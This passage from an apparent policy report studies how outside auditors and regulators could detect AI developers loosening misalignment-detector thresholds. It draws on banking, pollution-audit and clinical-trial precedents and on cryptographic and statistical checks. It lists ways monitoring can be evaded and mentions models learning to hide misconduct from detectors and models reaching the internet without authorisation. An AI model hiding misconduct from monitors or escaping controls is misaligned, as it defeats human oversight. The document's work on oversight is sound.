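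The current rules, which call the yellow zone "amber", also prevent several tricks that an AI developer could use. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts a day as an exception if the bank cannot calculate its loss or its value-at-risk. An AI rule could similarly count a transcript as flagged if the developer fails to score it. Banks must also count exceptions twice, once using their actual losses and once using the losses they would have made without trading that day. The higher count applies, so a bank gains nothing by choosing between the two.

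The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains how to find the boundaries for other sample sizes. The yellow zone begins at the lowest count that a sound model would stay at or below at least 95% of the time, and the red zone begins at the equivalent count for 99.99%. For the invented detector's 10,000 transcripts, yellow would begin at 117 flags and red at 139. The model with 50 deceptive transcripts would have about a 54% chance of landing in yellow and 44% in red, so it would almost never pass unnoticed, whereas it passes a quarter of the time with the single trigger of 130. About 5% of harmless models would also land in yellow, which is tolerable if the response there is only to read the flagged transcripts.

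### How banks responded

A bank can avoid exceptions by reporting a higher value-at-risk, but this costs it money because its capital requirement is roughly the multiplier times the value-at-risk. The bank therefore has a reason not to overstate its risk, and the zones discourage it from understating it. A developer that raises its detector's cutoff gets fewer flags and faces no penalty for doing so. Copying the Basel zones without adding some penalty for a high cutoff would therefore leave out half of the mechanism.

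Even with both halves in place, banks seem to have gamed their models. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. If a bank estimates its risk honestly, its financial strength should not affect how often its losses exceed its estimate, which is called an exception. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Begley and colleagues estimate that the bank understated its risk by about 20%. A bank short of capital saves money immediately by understating its risk, and any penalty comes later, if at all.

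The zones also affected what banks reported. Begley and colleagues sorted banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. Banks with three or fewer, which could expect to finish the year in the green zone, averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter. Banks with four to eight, which were probably heading for yellow anyway, averaged 2.38. The likely explanation is that the first group reported carefully to avoid extra scrutiny, while the second had less to gain from doing so.

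Only 24 of the observations were in the second group, and bad quarters tend to follow each other in a financial crisis, so the raw comparison exaggerates the effect. After the researchers allowed for differences between banks and between quarters, the gap shrank to roughly one exception. If AI developers respond in the same way, a developer that has already set off an alarm will have less reason to count honestly next time. The response to alarms should therefore keep getting more demanding as the count rises.

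Banks also estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and here supervisors approve the models in advance. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined German loans after a 2007 reform that let banks use these estimates to set their capital requirements. Supervisors certified the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years only some of a bank's estimates affected its capital requirements.

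This allowed the researchers to compare estimates for the same firm in the same year. Banks put the probability of default 22 to 29% lower when the estimate affected their capital. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

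The supervisors had approved these models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters. The understatement was worst for loans the banks made after the reform, so a supervisor looking for sudden changes in existing estimates when a portfolio came under the new rules would have found little. A developer whose threshold needs approval could do something similar by leaving its registered detector alone and building the next one to give lower scores.

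*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks that had jointly lent to the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Differences between borrowers cannot explain this, because the banks were judging the same loans.

The evidence does not show that the fixed Basel zones were useless. The loan studies examined approved estimates, not the 250-day test, and Begley and colleagues could detect understatement only because banks had to publish their exceptions. But an AI regulator would lack an advantage that bank supervisors have, because market prices show by the end of each day whether a bank lost more than it predicted, whereas a deceptive transcript that the detector misses may never be discovered.

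### Who pays the auditor

An auditor could set the threshold, or measure whether a developer has crossed one. Either job is hard to do honestly when the client can hire someone else. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably did not take them.

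The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other factories paid.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
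- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The clearest results concern particulates, a form of air pollution with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75 to 100% of it), and only 7% were above it. When the engineers measured the same factories, 19% of their readings were just below the limit and 59% were above it. Under the new system, the share of auditors' readings just below the limit fell to 39%, a large improvement. Only 14% of the engineers' readings were in that range, however, so some false reporting continued.

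Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not explain all of the improvement. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

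The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. A factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor who faced repeat measurements could still gain future business from a reputation for leniency if auditors were not assigned at random.

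There are far fewer AI developers than factories in Gujarat, and far fewer auditors who could assess them. Randomly assigning auditors from a pool of three firms would offer only modest protection, particularly if each firm hoped to sell the developers other services. But repeating a measurement would be easier than in Gujarat, because pollution changes between visits, whereas a second auditor could run the same detector on the same stored transcripts and should get almost the same scores.

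In Gujarat the law set the limit, so auditors could help their clients only by reporting false readings. An auditor who set the limit could openly choose a loose one and call it a professional judgement, and repeating the measurements would not expose the favour. This is a strong reason to have auditors check thresholds but not choose them, even if someone other than the developer assigns and pays them.

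### Committees that watch clinical trials

In a clinical trial, an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician, reviews the interim results, but the trial's designers normally write down the stopping limits before the results come in. These limits have to allow for repeated looks, because a researcher who tests at the usual 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions has about a 14% chance of a false positive. One common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, keeps the overall chance at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, the test statistic at look k has to exceed 2.04 × √(5/k), which gives limits of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

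Designers can set limits for harm as well as benefit, and harm limits are more like misalignment alarms. The Women's Health Initiative, a US trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women, had a limit for breast cancer cases. In May 2002 the count crossed that limit, and an overall index also suggested that the treatment was doing more harm than good. The trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping, and the trial ended after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

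Committees generally treat the limits as strong guidance. They may recommend stopping a trial before it reaches a limit, for example because of an unexpected side effect, or continuing after it reaches one. This discretion is less dangerous when the people who have it gain nothing from either result.

At the invented developer, such a committee could take over from the two engineers who see the scores early. It would receive the count, compare it with the registered trigger of 130, and tell the company only whether the alarm had sounded. Nobody responsible for the release would know whether the count was 60 or 129, which would make it harder to adjust the next model's threshold to fit the count.

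This arrangement is weak because the company usually appoints and pays the committee and may reject its advice. A drug company that rejected the advice would later have to explain why to the regulator that decides whether it can sell the drug. Most AI developers need no comparable approval, so their committee would need some other way to draw attention to its advice, such as a right to publish its recommendation.

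### Dividing the job

A regulator can specify the performance a cutoff must achieve and let each developer calculate the cutoff for its own detector. For example, it could require a false positive rate of 1% on an approved reference set and a detection rate of at least 65% on a secret set that the regulator keeps. Requiring every developer to use the same cutoff, such as 2.326, wouldn't make sense because their detectors may give scores on entirely different scales.

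It seems best for a public body to set the required error rates and for the developer to build a detector that meets them. Setting the rates involves a value judgement, and a public body has a better claim to make it than a company or its auditor, since the public bears most of the harm from misses. Building the detector is a technical problem, and the developer has the people to solve it. A minimum detection rate would also give the developer a reason it now lacks to avoid a high cutoff, since raising the cutoff too far would make the detector fail the test.

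Regulators do not yet have enough data to choose these numbers well. They might begin with a provisional industry standard and replace it after a year or two of published results. They should also expect their choice to last. The boundaries of the Basel zones have stayed at five and ten exceptions since 1996. AI developers may replace a detector several times a year, so it is safer for the law to fix the error rates and the method of calculating the cutoff, rather than the cutoff itself.

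Under a common standard, developers may all build detectors that do well on the regulator's secret set but miss the same kinds of misconduct. The regulator would have to keep adding new kinds of misconduct to the set, and would depend partly on the developers to find them.

### What current rules require

None of the main laws and voluntary agreements sets a numerical threshold for misalignment. They mostly call for developers to write their own thresholds and, in some cases, to let outsiders check their work.

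| Rule | Who defines the thresholds | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer, under rules about their form | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, in a published framework | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer, in a published framework | No annual audit |
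| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, in a published framework | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 | Outside auditors, due by 31 December 2026 |

The EU Code, published in July 2025, is the most specific about thresholds. Signing it is voluntary, but is one way for a developer to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter lists loss of control over a model among the risks that every signatory must assess. For each of these risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and may also refer to its propensities (what it tends to do). A developer could therefore use a rate of flags to define a tier, but doesn't have to.

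The Code calls for independent external evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help create more.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This would expose a loosened threshold, but only if the framework stated the original one.

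SB 53 also comes closer than the other rules to defining a misalignment alarm. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A single case is enough to require a report, so there is no rate to adjust. But the developer decides whether the risk is materially higher, and it will miss the deception if its detector's cutoff is too high.

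New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The auditors will probably spend much of their time checking whether a developer followed its own framework, in which case a developer with a loose threshold could pass. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June proposal would write these three state laws into federal law and override the states. Unless Congress added a rule on thresholds, developers throughout the country would still choose their own.

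President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those standards could include a misalignment threshold, but nothing the White House has announced suggests that they will.

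*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines. That may change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the Accord binding. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the agreement and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is a good one because each company hires its own auditor under the Accord, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

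## How can an outside auditor tell whether a threshold was moved?

An auditor can tell whether a threshold was moved only by comparing it with a record of its earlier value. The developer normally keeps that record, so the first step is to create one that the developer cannot alter, no matter who appoints and pays the auditor. The auditor can then check whether the behavior of the detector in use still matches the record.

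### Sealing a registration

A developer that keeps its threshold secret during a test can still prove afterwards that it chose the threshold beforehand. It does this with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing the threshold in the file from 2.326 to 2.5 gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string, or to recover a file from its string.

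The invented developer would proceed as follows:

1. It writes the whole registration, including the trigger of 130, in one file.
2. It adds a secret, which is a random number about 77 digits long.
3. It hashes the file and the secret together and sends the string to a public log, which returns a signed and dated receipt.
4. It scores the transcripts and decides whether to release the model.
5. It publishes the file and the secret, so that anyone can hash them and compare the result with the string in the log.

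The secret prevents outsiders from guessing the hidden values. If the developer published everything except the trigger and hashed the file without a secret, an outsider could fill in every trigger from 1 to 1,000, hash each version and see which one matched the published hash, all in under a second. Hiding the cutoff too, to three decimal places between 0 and 5, would give five million versions, which a laptop could try in minutes. Including the secret creates too many possible versions for any computer to try.

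The seal proves that the developer wrote this file by the date in the log, but not that it wrote no others. The developer could seal five registrations with cutoffs from 2.326 to 2.5, all with genuine dates, then score the model and open only one that gives no alarm. To prevent this, the log has to list every registration under the developer's and model's names, and the developer has to open all of them by a fixed date. The auditor should count an unopened registration as an alarm, just as bank supervisors count a day without a calculated loss as an exception.

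### Logs that nobody can rewrite

The simplest way to date a string is to send it to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the current time. But the auditor has to trust the authority not to backdate strings, and cannot see how many others the developer had stamped. A public log that only allows additions is better on both counts.

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued these certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then designed public logs of certificates, which website owners can check for certificates they didn't request. Chrome and Safari now reject publicly issued certificates without evidence that they were logged.

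Each log hashes its entries, joins the resulting strings in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string, called the root, remains. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the root. The operator regularly signs and publishes the root, and can prove with a few strings that the newest version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. An auditor needs about 20 strings to check that a log of a million entries contains a particular registration.

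A dishonest operator could show the auditor one log and everyone else another, so independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive. This would be easy for AI thresholds because a log with a few hundred entries a year is small enough for several organisations to keep complete copies.

The log shows that the threshold was registered no later than the logged date, but the auditor also needs to know that the detector's scores were produced after the registration. The auditor can check this by choosing the test prompts at random once the registration is in the log. The developer cannot have scored the resulting transcripts before registering the threshold, although it may have scored others from the same model.

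### Changes that leave the number alone

A developer can make an alarm less sensitive while its cutoff stays at 2.326 and its trigger at 130. Each way of doing this needs a different check:

| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| Retrain the detector but keep its name | Hash the detector's files and compare the result with the registration |
| Average the token scores differently | Rerun the detector on the reference set and compare the scores as well as the flags |
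| Add a filter after the detector | Send new transcripts through the live system and count the flags before and after each stage |
| Drop transcripts, or score a smaller share of them | Match the list of scored transcripts against the model's usage logs |
| Switch the detector off for some traffic | Plant transcripts that should raise a flag in every kind of traffic |

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that the last check could have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no flag counts in which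 to notice a suspicious drop. A planted request for help with a biological weapon would have exposed the gap on the first day. These filters look for misuse by people, and nothing suggests that anyone disabled them on purpose, but a misalignment detector could stop working in the same way without any change to its registered threshold.

Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test its safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that it had other, unknown problems of this kind.

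In a separate case, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched the transcripts for tests in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation. It found four, including one from January 2026 that it did not discover until August. A developer that keeps only its flags could not run either search, so the auditor should insist that it keep the transcripts too.

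### Rerunning the frozen detector

The auditor first reruns the hypothetical detector on the reference set of 100,000 harmless transcripts. The developer has registered the hashes of both, so the auditor can confirm that they are the originals. The detector should flag the same 1,000 transcripts as before. If the cutoff has been raised to 2.5, it will flag only about 621.

It will also flag about 621 if someone has changed the averaging so that every score falls by 0.174. The auditor can distinguish this from a new cutoff by checking the scores, because only the change in averaging alters them.

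This test is very sensitive because it involves no sampling error. Raising the cutoff only to 2.35 removes about 61 of the 1,000 flags, and the auditor can identify each one. The main innocent cause of a mismatch is rounding, because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time. If that changes scores by up to 0.001, about five of the 100,000 transcripts are close enough to the cutoff to gain or lose a flag. Rounding can explain those mismatches, but not a missing flag on a transcript that scored 2.4.

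A rerun tests only the detector the developer hands over. The developer could give the auditor the registered version while monitoring its models with one that flags less. It could even train a new detector to reproduce the old flags on the reference set, since it knows which transcripts the set contains.

### Counting flags on fresh transcripts

For the second test, the auditor collects 5,000 new harmless transcripts of the same kinds as the reference set and runs them through the live system, preferably without the developer knowing which transcripts these are. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector should flag about 50, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 7.

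Suppose the detector flags 31 out of 5,000. That is 2.7 standard deviations below the expected count, and a count this low would occur by chance only about once in 400 tests. A cutoff of 2.5 would produce almost exactly this count, since it would flag about 0.62% of the 5,000.

A count of 31 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone moved the cutoff. An auditor who runs 20 such tests on honest developers has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one result this low. The new transcripts may also be easier than the old ones, perhaps because they include less fiction about fraud. The transcripts also may not be independent. If they come in groups of ten from the same user, with a correlation of 0.1 between flags within a group, the standard deviation rises to 9.7 and a count of 31 is only two standard deviations below the expected count.

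The raw scores would help the auditor decide between these explanations. If about 19 unflagged transcripts scored between 2.326 and 2.5, the cutoff has moved. If the detector flagged about 50 transcripts and the final list contains 31, a later filter removed about 19. If all the scores are low, the auditor can run the registered detector on the same transcripts. Low scores from that detector too would suggest that the transcripts are easy, while normal scores would mean that the developer is using a different detector.

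The test can also miss real changes. With the cutoff at 2.5, the count will be above 31 nearly half the time. Using 20,000 transcripts would help a lot, because the expected counts would be 200 and 124, more than five standard deviations apart. But if the cutoff moved only to 2.35, an auditor would need about 240,000 transcripts to expect a shortfall of even three standard deviations. Rerunning the detector is an easier way to find such a small change, if the developer is using the detector it handed over.

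### Scores just below the line

Someone could also avoid an alarm by altering a few scores, for example by shortening borderline transcripts until their scores fall below the cutoff of 2.326. The auditor can check for unusually many scores just below the cutoff and unusually few just above it. Economists look for the same kind of bunching around the significance threshold, and the false pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit.

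In the invented test with 50 deceptive transcripts, about 31 scores should fall within 0.1 below the cutoff and 25 within 0.1 above it. If someone pushes ten transcripts from above the cutoff to below it, the counts become about 41 and 15. The difference between them is then 2.7 standard deviations larger than expected, which is suspicious. But the developer needs to remove only seven flags to bring the count from 137 to 130, and pushing seven transcripts below the cutoff makes the difference only 1.9 standard deviations larger than expected.

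The pattern depends on the method of cheating. Deleting transcripts leaves a gap above the threshold but no bulge below it, while moving the threshold leaves the distribution of scores smooth. A bulge can also appear without anyone altering the scores, if the developer trained the model until its transcripts stopped setting off the detector. Such a bulge would still matter, because the model might have learned to hide its misconduct from the detector rather than to stop.

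### Proofs that keep the detector secret

These tests require access to the detector or its scores, which the developer may not want to give. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The developer would publish seals for the model, the probe and the cutoff. For each transcript, it would then prove that the sealed model and probe give a score above or below the sealed cutoff. Software turns the calculation into a large set of equations, and the auditor checks random combinations of them. A false result would almost certainly fail this check.

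The probe's computation is easy to prove because it needs only one multiplication per activation. But the activations come from the language model, so the proof must also cover the billions of multiplications that produce them. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundred times smaller. Today's leading models are much larger than either.

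At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 10,000 transcripts would take a single machine more than three months. The auditor could instead demand proofs for 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, which would take about ten days. If the developer had secretly raised the cutoff from 2.326 to 2.5, leaving 41 transcripts unflagged that should have been flagged, the sample would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The developer could not prove that such a transcript scored below 2.326.

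Attested hardware adds far less overhead. Some processors contain a secret key and can use it to sign a statement that a program with a particular hash ran and gave a particular result. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced throughput by 4 to 8%.

However, the auditor has to trust the chip. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how an attacker with physical access to a server can extract such keys from recent Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment, and then forge the signed statements. A developer that owns its servers has this access, so running the test on machines that someone else controls would be safer.

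An auditor can use either method to confirm that a given transcript produced a given result, but not that the developer submitted every transcript or had not already run the same calculation privately.

### What METR has been allowed to see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety reports are the closest existing practice. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic's report (2025) relies mostly on evidence up to 20 August, when the company finished the draft it sent for review. Anthropic then edited the report further, partly in response to the reviews. Dating the evidence is good practice, but only someone who kept the August draft can see what the edits changed.

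METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6, went into more detail than the previous review. Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of its own internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

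METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found weaknesses in its argument. One was that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how much misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its conclusions. Without a stated threshold, an auditor cannot tell whether the developer later moved it.

The other weakness was in a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But according to the technical report Anthropic had published with the model, three of them had first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thinks the follow-up could have pressured them. Following up with only those five resembles rescoring only the transcripts that set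 off an alarm. METR could point this out because Anthropic had published the original answers.

METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Coverage affects an alarm as much as the cutoff does, because a developer that halves the share it monitors will see about half as many flags. METR further recommended setting aside some alignment tests that nobody may use while improving a model, so that good results on them reflect more than practice.

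Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR kept both versions of its review and listed what it had removed. Developers could likewise keep the old and new versions of their thresholds and list what they changed.

METR does not always agree with the company. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks.

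Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared five days later, but they had agreed to it under the old terms and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They therefore could not rerun a detector, which a team with employee-like access might be able to do.

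As auditors have gained more access, more of their evidence has been kept secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction would be less of a problem in an audit of a threshold, because the auditor could withhold every detail of the detector and still tell the public whether the registered threshold was the one in use.

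### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The company said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, so its next report will probably need a review unless the redactions are minor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but the Trust had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

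In a full review, reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They comment on the reasoning and the redactions, and may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information. But Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after it goes to the board, when the chief executive has already approved it. They have 30 days to comment, so they may finish long after a model is in use. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

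The policy also provides for a roughly annual third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. Under the current policy, this review would reveal little about a detector. If Anthropic registered its thresholds, the reviewer could check whether it had kept to them, because that would be a question of procedure.

Anthropic has also tried using a model as a reviewer. The Next Web reports that the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the August Risk Report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model wrote a review that called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A model can search far more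 records than a person, but in this case a Claude model was assessing the risk from Claude models, and a misaligned model would have reason to overlook evidence of a moved threshold.

### Public change logs

Change logs let people without special access do some of the auditing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, lists edits that the company made three days after publication. In one of them, Anthropic clarified that it had tested only one key component of a monitoring system against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

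Another edit also weakened a claim. In the original *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic said it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In the corrected version, it claims only a path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of misalignment it had already found in this model. The change log accurately describes this edit as a clarification, but readers need the old text to see that Anthropic's stated confidence had fallen.

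Outsiders can also check whether a company followed its published policy. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* quotes the conditions under which Anthropic had promised to discuss a new model's risks, and argues that the conditions applied but the company missed the deadline. An auditor would need a published rule to make the same kind of argument about a detector's threshold.

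### What only insiders know

No log, rerun or proof can show that the developer did not privately score the model before registering the threshold. An engineer can run a copy of the probe on a few thousand transcripts and delete the results, and every later check will still pass.

Complete internal records would make it harder to move a threshold undetected. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for problems, including misconduct by staff. An auditor with access to such logs could check whether anyone used the detector on the new model before the registration date. But the developer runs the logging system, and one wrong setting can stop a system from recording anything, as happened on the contractor platforms.

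An employee who saw scores before the threshold was registered can tell the auditor. Registration makes such a report specific enough to investigate, for example "we scored this model two days before we registered." The developer could strengthen this check by having everyone involved sign a statement that they had seen no scores before registration, since people may be less willing to sign a false statement than to stay silent about an early look.

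Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. The company promises to protect staff who report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. If the company confirms a serious breach, it must tell the board but can choose whether to tell the public.

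Whistleblowers can report only what they have seen, and secrecy measures reduce the number of people who see anything. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but it now guarantees them to only about 200. The invented developer lets only two engineers see scores early. This makes it harder for the scores to influence the threshold, but if that happened, only those two engineers could report it.
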